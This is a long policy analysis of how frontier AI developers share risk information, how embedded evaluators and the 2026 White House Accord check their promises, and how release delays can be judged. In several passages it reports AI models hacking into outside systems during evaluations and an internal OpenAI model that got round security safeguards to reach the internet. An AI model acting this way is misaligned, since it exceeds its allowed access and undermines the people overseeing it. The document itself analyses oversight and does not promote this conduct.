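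This is good evidence that frontier developers will tell their own government about a serious danger and coordinate their public statements, but much weaker evidence that they will share risk information with each other. The statement does not show whether either company gave the other its methods, or even whether they found the same weaknesses.

### Why companies hold back

A frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and it can damage the first company to disclose more than those that follow. In his essay, Amodei calls July's events the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", although he acknowledges that similar, less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that expects a problem to be named after it may prefer to let a rival disclose it first.

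Trade secrets are a further obstacle, because a report on a dangerous ability can reveal what an unreleased model does well and how its developer tested it. A working jailbreak also becomes more dangerous with each person who receives it.

Companies also worry about what a government will do with the information. The June export controls on Anthropic's models are an example. Lawfare reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns about the Fable 5 jailbreak to the government, which then raised them with Anthropic. The two sides disagree about Anthropic's response. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the issue at first, while a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve it. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak,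 and said that other public models could do the same thing.

Whoever is right, the other developers saw a company's models taken off the market for weeks because of a rival's report. The Forum's limits on use wouldn't have prevented this even if they had applied, because they restrict what a company does with information it receives from others, and Amazon had found the jailbreak itself. A new agreement could require a member to send the evidence to the affected developer at the same time as it tells a government. The developer could then start on a fix immediately, or explain why the finding is less serious than it looks. The agreement would need an exception for cases where the member has good reason to think the developer would conceal the problem.

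Executive Order 14409 makes government access to a model subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but doesn't define those rules. It also doesn't specify whether officials may use what they learn in a voluntary review as grounds for export controls. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on when the public can obtain sensitive information that companies give to agencies, and on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share with each other.

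Cybersecurity has a partial solution in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies tell each other or the federal government about signs of an attack and ways to stop it. Wiley Rein lists confidentiality and protection from liability, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement among the benefits. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests, and sharing it doesn't waive legal privilege.

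The Act probably covers only some AI risks. It should cover reports that hackers are trying to steal a model's weights, and reports of a jailbreak that criminals are using to attack computers. It probably doesn't cover a finding that a model can help design a biological virus, or that it hides its intentions from its monitors. The Senate bill on sharing security risks, which hasn't become law, would cover more of these risks.

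The Act has also lapsed twice, for six weeks in autumn 2025 and briefly in early 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). It was then due to expire on 30 September. According to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026), the House approved an extension only until 11 December, six days after the cryptography statement. At the launch of Gold Eagle, an official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

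Developers can copy some of these protections by contract. They could promise not to sue each other over an honest mistake in a warning, use a rival's report in their marketing, or show it to staff who work on competing products. These promises shouldn't protect a company that conceals an incident or ignores a warning. A contract can't stop a regulator or an injured customer from suing, so companies will probably keep their most damaging findings to themselves unless a law protects companies that share them or penalizes companies that don't.

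## Checking that companies keep their promises

A company can promise to hold a model for safety review and then let its staff use it every day, and rivals will see only that the company hasn't released it. A company gains more from cheating the longer rivals take to notice, so an agreement needs someone who can check what happens inside the company.

### What a checker needs to see

Suppose the first usable version of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier timetable, appears on 1 March 2027, and the developer promises that only safety testers will use it until 31 March.

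The checker first has to know that the model under review is the one that is later released. On 1 March the developer can compute a cryptographic hash of Heron's weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and give it to the checker. If the released model produces the same string, it has the same weights. The string reveals almost nothing about the model, so a company can share it even if it wants to keep the model's details secret.

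If the strings differ, the checker has to find out what training took place in between, which requires records of what the company's computers were doing. A big training run is hard to hide. Suppose it takes 10^26 operations, and the company has 50,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run lasts

10^26 / (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. But a further round of training with 1% as much computing takes only 14 hours, and that may be enough to change how Heron behaves. The checker therefore needs complete records, not a look at the data centre once a month.

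To check internal deployment, the checker needs the list of who may use Heron and the logs of who did. The logs should include AI agents, because an agent that writes research code can call Heron without any person opening it. The checker can also compare the logs with the computing records. If the logged use would need only 2,000 chips but 6,000 are running Heron, some use was not logged.

Test logs have to include abandoned and failed runs, or the developer can show the checker only the flattering ones. Even complete logs don't help if nobody searches them properly. Anthropic's first review of its evaluation runs, after OpenAI's July incident, found three intrusions into real systems but missed a fourth, by Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Finds 4th Claude AI Hacking Incident Missed in Earlier Review* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the company then went through 481 million transcripts. An outsider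 who saw only the first review's conclusions would have had little reason to doubt them.

Release decisions leave the least evidence. The checker should see what the safety staff recommended, who disagreed and when the executives decided. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Test logs alone wouldn't have shown this, so the checker would have needed to read the internal messages or talk to someone who wrote them.

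### Who can do the checking

An internal team is the quickest to set up, knows where the records are, and can stop a mistake on the day it happens. But its members work for the people whose decisions they are checking. In the two cases above, an internal review missed something and executives reportedly ignored a warning. Rivals also have little reason to trust a company's report about itself.

Outside auditors are more believable than the companies themselves, but they usually depend on those companies for evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and answered questions in writing and in conversation. METR thought this was much closer to proper scrutiny than earlier reviews, but acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have worked if the developer had been trying to game them.

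An auditor can still reach an unwelcome conclusion from such material. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, among other problems. This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but it doesn't show that such a review can stop a release, since METR had no power to stop one.

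Auditors also miss things because they are on site for only part of the year. An auditor who visits a company for two fortnights a year is there for 4 weeks out of 52, which gives about an 8% chance of being present in any given week. If the company keeps full records that staff can't edit, the auditor can check the other 48 weeks later, but a hold that ended months ago is no longer worth enforcing.

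Embedded evaluators are at the company most of the time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as able to watch models being trained, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They should therefore notice if the company breaks its promise to hold a release while there is still time to correct it. But after a year of sharing an office with the company's staff, they may start to see problems the way the staff do.

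Employees know the most and often find out first. An engineer on Heron would learn within hours that colleagues were using it. But an employee who speaks up can lose their job, and may see only a small part of what is going on. Embedded evaluators can't read every message, so they need staff to bring concerns to them, and they can check an employee's claim without publishing it.

### The White House Accord

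The accord of 29 September 2026 relies mostly on internal teams and auditors to check compliance. Duball called it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Anthropic and most press reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers for AI. Trump posted the document online. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Trump signed it, along with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

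According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
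3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the signatories accepted them anyway.

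The first layer covers training as well as release, which is an improvement on the 2023 White House commitments, whose testing regime applied only to major public releases. But the reported terms contain no review window, and they don't give the auditor or the government the power to stop a release. A company could follow all four layers and still release a model the day after its auditor reports that the controls don't work.

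The board committee comes closest to being able to stop a release, because a board can already overrule its executives. But it probably would not do so often, since directors answer to shareholders, who lose money when a launch is delayed. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so directors who blocked a launch he wanted could lose their seats.

The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He also talked of a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't name its members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that Trump would go easy on OpenAI, but it could give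 him a reason to, which matters because the accord depends on his disapproval for enforcement. Anthropic's Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which still calls the accord "nonbinding". The right-hand column below lists points left unsettled by the published commitments, as Stan describes them.

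| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see and publish, and when the work must be finished |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | How distant the dates may be |
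| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check whether the company is complying | What follows if the committee finds a breach, or doesn't meet |

The dates are in an odd order, since each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor might use that month to argue for stricter standards, but the company could also write standards that it already meets. The board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has reported. A drafter who adapts this schedule should put the standards first, then the auditor's report, then the committee's review.

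Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, might help enforce the promises. He is the FTC chairman who distrusted calls for an antitrust exemption. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that told customers it had a working audit when it didn't might face a case. Companies could reduce that risk by promising very little.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

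Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to the embedded evaluators in his three-step plan. That description is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company provides would satisfy the accord's reported terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further than those terms require.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment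 risks.

METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the redactions and disagree with them, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

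| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish; OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, which METR may criticise | Confidential information |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses free computing credit | The same for METR; the other three have their own funding arrangements |

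On paper, METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger. An agreed scope can leave out the part of the company where somebody breaks a hold, and "confidential information" could describe almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. A delay could make a warning about next week's launch useless, even if it would not harm a study of last year's training methods. OpenAI's plan has the advantage of involving four organisations that have different skills and may disagree with each other. Because METR is present at both companies, it can also tell whether they apply similar standards without passing one company's secrets to the other, much like the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

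The first big test of the Anthropic arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

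METR also states that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. The assessment may have had its own terms, but drafters should note how easily a single assessment can be exempted from a general rule.

Anthropic has a reasonable motive for withholding the evidence, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it and undermine pacing. But this means readers can't check METR's conclusion. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might well have reached a different view.

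METR had less trouble with redactions earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It declared that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects differ, but it suggests that evaluators who see more of a company can publish a smaller share of what they see.

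An agreement could reduce this problem by sending the unredacted version to a second reader, such as CAISI or another evaluator with no stake in the company. The second reader would publish only whether the evidence supports the conclusion. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. People who can repeat a test have less need to trust whoever ran it first.

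### Who pays the checker

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard fairly well. It is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it does use what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning model use that the developers don't charge for. A company that withdrew these tokens could make METR's work much harder without affecting METR's funding.

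Anthropic's other large arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding embedded evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture can probably afford to lose one client, but its evaluation team might not feel that it can. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so bad news about AI models is bad for its other customers.

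Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by Gyges (2026), argues that it isn't. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw from many cases if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

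Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the lack of a veto partly addresses the complaint. METR also publicly criticized the February risk report, which is evidence against the idea that friends can't be frank. The staffing objection still looks right, because the six at Anthropic are more than a fifth of the 27 technical staff listed on METR's website, and METR now has to cover OpenAI as well. The objection about authority also still looks right, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave.

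Stricter rules are hard to apply because few people understand frontier models well, and most of them have worked with, or near, the companies that build them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the evaluators' independence. Excluding everyone with a connection to the companies could leave auditors who are independent but easy to fool. If every developer paid into a shared fund and an outside body chose the evaluators, the evaluators would at least not have to fear losing a client. Signatories could set this up themselves, and it would cost them little more than paying separately.

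### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

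The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still send something that company rules forbid. Without seeing the rules and the messages, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a sensible policy or used one as a pretext.

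OpenAI employees who have heard Korbak's version now have a reason to check with a manager before answering an evaluator's question, or not to answer it, largely regardless of who is right. An embedded evaluator then hears much less from staff, despite still having a desk and a laptop. The agreement OpenAI signed with METR about five weeks later may give staff a clearer way to talk to evaluators if it spells out what they can say.

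The law gives little protection to employees who talk to an embedded evaluator. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator. An agreement should therefore let employees discuss anything related to safety with the evaluator, in private and without asking permission. It should list the few exceptions, such as customer data, and require someone outside the company to review any alleged breach before the employee can be fired. The evaluator should also be free to publish the number of such cases.

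### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom American regulators place inside the largest banks. Their daily work is similar, since both sit among the staff, read internal records and learn about decisions before the public does. Unlike the examiners, however, METR's team has no legal power to insist on this access if the company objects.

A federal bank examiner has a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs and can question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If the examiner finds a dangerous practice, the regulator can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to stop. METR can only ask Anthropic for information and, if Anthropic refuses, publish that fact.

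National banks pay for their own supervision through fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, so industry funding alone doesn't make oversight unworkable. But a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement. Senior examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined, which partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired.

METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it can warn the public, while their reports are normally secret. But publicity is almost the only power an embedded evaluator has, so redaction weakens METR far more than it would weaken an examiner, whose full report goes to an agency that can act on it.

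Legal powers don't guarantee good results either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open supervisory findings against it. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors didn't grasp how serious the bank's problems were and didn't make the bank act quickly enough to fix the ones they found. An evaluator that has weaker powers and oversees a faster-changing industry will probably do worse.

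Amodei's proposed legislation would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Until something like it passes, a contract can reproduce parts of the examiner's role. For example, it can set a two-year term for the evaluator and require the company to give six months' public notice before ending it early. It can bar evaluators from working for the company for a year afterwards. It can also require the company to give the government any finding that a hold has been broken, unredacted and within a day or two, so that it reaches someone who may have the power to respond.

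## Judging whether releases were delayed

An evaluator inside a company can see whether the company held a model back as promised. Everyone else has to rely on announcements and press reports, and companies often announce a delay without giving the original launch date.

### What to record

For each case, it helps to write down the same six things:

1. The date the company had planned, ideally from a statement it made before the delay.
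2. The actual date, separately for trusted partners and the general public.
3. The reason the company gave.
4. Whether any agreement required the delay.
5. Whether staff went on using the model.
6. What rivals released in the meantime.

The planned release date is the hardest fact to find, because companies usually keep launch dates from their rivals. In one of the few cases where the delay is easy to measure, Sam Altman announced in July 2025 that OpenAI had meant to release an open-weight model the following week but needed more time for safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August, roughly three weeks late. Analytics Insight noted that the July postponement was the model's second. An independent tester that already held the planned dates in confidence could measure the delay in other cases.

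The fifth item shows what the company delayed. If staff keep using a model while customers wait, the company has delayed its sales but not necessarily its research. The sixth gives some idea of what the company lost by waiting.

### Why a delay after an agreement proves little

Suppose the companies that signed an agreement took 60 days from first internal use to general release before it and 90 days afterwards, while companies that didn't sign went from 50 days to 75 over the same period. Something other than the agreement slowed everybody by about 25 days, so the agreement explains only about 5 of the signers' 30 extra days.

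A delay that follows an agreement may have another cause. A frightening incident may push companies both to sign an agreement and to delay their models, so that the two appear together although neither caused the other. Companies also prefer to sign promises that match what they already intend to do. A company may also cite safety because it is a more flattering explanation than a late model or a shortage of computing power.

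An outsider can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real delay. Once a review window is routine, a company will allow for it when it sets a launch date. The model then comes out on schedule, and comparing planned and actual dates shows no delay, even though the agreement added a month.

A delay that coincides with an agreement may also have another cause. On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. The accord has no provision for holding releases, and OpenAI had trouble with its own models that month.

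The best evidence of a delay would be a case where a company had finished a model and wanted to launch it, but waited because a clause required it to. None of the following cases meets all of these conditions.

| Case | Planned date | What happened | Stated reason | Did an agreement require it? | Internal use | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, 2023 | None | No leading developer paused | None | No | Continued | Google was training Gemini |
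| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | Released 5 August 2025 | Safety tests | No | Not reported | Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None published | Trusted partners only, from 7 April 2026 | Hacking ability | No | Continued | GPT-5.5 was public by June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Already released | Offline from 12 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | Export controls | No | Foreign staff barred | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 |
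| GPT-5.6 | Probably 26 June | General release on 9 July | White House request | No | No limit announced | Fable 5 returned |
| Astra and OpenAI's training pause | None published | Two-week training pause; release from 3 September | Security and hacking ability | Only OpenAI's own framework | Partly paused | Fable 5 was on sale |
| OpenAI's September delay | None published | Training delayed; a release pulled | A model got round safeguards | No | Not reported | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon |
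| Gemini 4 Argon | None published | Trusted partners first, from 30 September | No delay confirmed | Not confirmed | Not reported | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic's next training run | November | January at the earliest | Security and alignment | No | The model doesn't exist yet | OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's new frontier releases | None published | General release paused | Misuse filters not good enough | No | Allowed, but not for capabilities research in the first 14 days | OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra |

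### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

No leading developer announced a pause. In May, well within the six months, Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. In April, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, and he criticised the letter in the same remarks. His statement was consistent with a pause, but OpenAI had probably made its plans before the letter appeared.

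### Delays that companies chose

Anthropic clearly kept Mythos Preview from the public after the model was finished. How long the hold lasted is harder to judge because Anthropic never published a date for general release. Fable 5 followed nine weeks after the announcement, but it was a newer model, so some of those weeks were ordinary development.

Anthropic used part of the time for safety work. It says that in the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. It may also have had a commercial reason to go slowly, if the White House was right to doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power even to add more partners.

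OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is harder to describe because it stopped only some kinds of work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided one workload at a time what could restart.

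OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of its reasons for the pause. In its post of 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. On the same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI was already planning stricter security and the incident sped up those plans. Forlini describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

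Nobody outside OpenAI can say how late Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release date was unclear when the company announced on 7 August that it was slowing the model's development. A phased launch began on 3 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Horne's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get the model over the following week. The two-week training pause may have delayed the launch by two weeks, by less if other work was holding it up anyway, or by more if the new security took time to build.

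The government doesn't seem to have asked for this delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". No agreement with rivals required it either. OpenAI was following its own Preparedness Framework, which committed it to slow down at this threshold until it had the right safeguards.

The Seoul commitments asked every signatory to have such a framework, but OpenAI had first published its own in 2023, the year before. The commitments may deserve some credit for making that framework harder to abandon. That effect can't be very strong, since Anthropic also signed in Seoul and later dropped its own promise to pause.

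The Astra case is fairly good evidence that a threshold written in advance can slow a company down, even with rivals close behind. It is weaker evidence that a threshold would slow a company that would rather not find its model had crossed it, because OpenAI ran and interpreted the tests itself.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down again in September, delaying training of its most powerful models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The same problem may have led OpenAI to pull the release Hale reported, or that may have been a separate case. Either way, OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone.

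### Delays that the government caused

The export controls of June 2026 cut off existing users' access to two models. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, while other partners waited longer.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Most holds don't restrict internal use, so this one may have slowed research more than a longer delay in customer access would have.

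Voluntary testing had gone ahead as intended and did not delay the release. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked broadly, and Anthropic launched the model. Three days later, the Amazon researchers' narrower jailbreak led to the export controls despite this testing.

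In this case, the new commitment came after the interruption. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress". When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic publicly promised to give the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help the evaluators. If a list of agreements and delays omitted exact dates, readers could easily conclude that these promises caused the hold.

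OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and gave it to a small group of partners, then released it to everyone on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. If OpenAI would otherwise have released it fully on the day of the announcement, the government's request delayed the full release by 13 days.

That is probably the best estimate, but it could be too high. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) cites the government's request as the reason for starting with a few partners, but it also connects the "phased release" to the company's own uncertainty about what the model could do. OpenAI might have chosen a short preview even without the request.

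OpenAI describes the hold as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) noted the contrast with what happened to Anthropic. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) also reports that the White House requested the delay and the company agreed. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models off the market. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests that it expected a longer delay if it refused.

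Executive Order 14409 was in force by then, but its review process wasn't. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the hold to timing, since the government had announced a plan to evaluate models but hadn't settled the details. Government pressure caused this delay, which provides little evidence of how the 30-day window works.

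### Did Gemini 4 Argon go through the 30-day review?

Google's Gemini 4 Argon plausibly had the full review. Google announced it on 30 September, eight weeks after the White House finished its framework, and gave trusted partners access before the public.

Google's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". Google followed it on 13 October with a post on safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, has sections on a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program and on independent external testing for hacking, for chemical and biological weapons, and for harmful manipulation. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers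 to Google's most expensive plan would get access next, with no date for a general launch.

This sequence fits a government review followed by a staged release, but Google might have done the same without any review, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both started with trusted partners before the framework existed. External testing doesn't show that a government review took place either, because a company can hire private testers.

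The review window comes before trusted partners get a model, so it can't be the 13 days between the announcement and the safety post. If partners received Argon on 30 September, a full 30-day review would have had to begin by 31 August. Confirming the review requires knowing when the government got access. Showing that it caused a delay also requires knowing when Google had planned to give Argon to partners, because a review that fitted into a gap in Google's schedule wouldn't have delayed anything.

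Argon therefore doesn't count here as a confirmed 30-day review, let alone a delay. Published start and end dates would show whether the review took place.

### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several steps that Amodei calls "voluntary and unilateral". They affect different stages of a model's life.

The first concerns pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Anthropic isn't satisfied in January, it will wait longer, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest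 AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Amodei named the months but not the exact dates, so the length of the delay is uncertain. A six-week wait ending on 1 January would have begun on 20 November. If Anthropic had meant to start on 1 November, the delay is at least two months. Outsiders also can't tell yet whether any release will be late, because the model was probably months from release anyway and Anthropic could make up some of the time later.

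*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams developing frontier models to safety projects. This could matter more than the six-week delay, because those employees aren't speeding up the next model in the meantime.

The second step is closest to an ordinary hold. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but current models stay on sale. There is no planned date to measure the pause against, and Anthropic would presumably decide for itself when the filters are good enough. The pause resembles the hold on Mythos Preview, which also lasted until the company had safeguards it trusted.

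The third is the 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", during which it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait restricts internal use, which the other holds mostly allowed, and doesn't delay customers' access. Staff can presumably still use the model for safety research.

ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. Newly listed shares can jump for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that investors tolerate safety delays and that a listed company can announce one without hurting its share price.

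### How much time the delays buy

Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's length.

The model's main assumption is that Anthropic continues its other research and development, as it says it will. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods in smaller experiments, so the big run that starts in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November. That improvement would make up for most of the lost time. Stopping all of Anthropic's research for six weeks should have a much larger effect. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

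The 14-day wait is much shorter than the training delay, but it has more effect in the project's model because it recurs with every new AI model, while the training delay happens only once. In the project's model, if the wait applied throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

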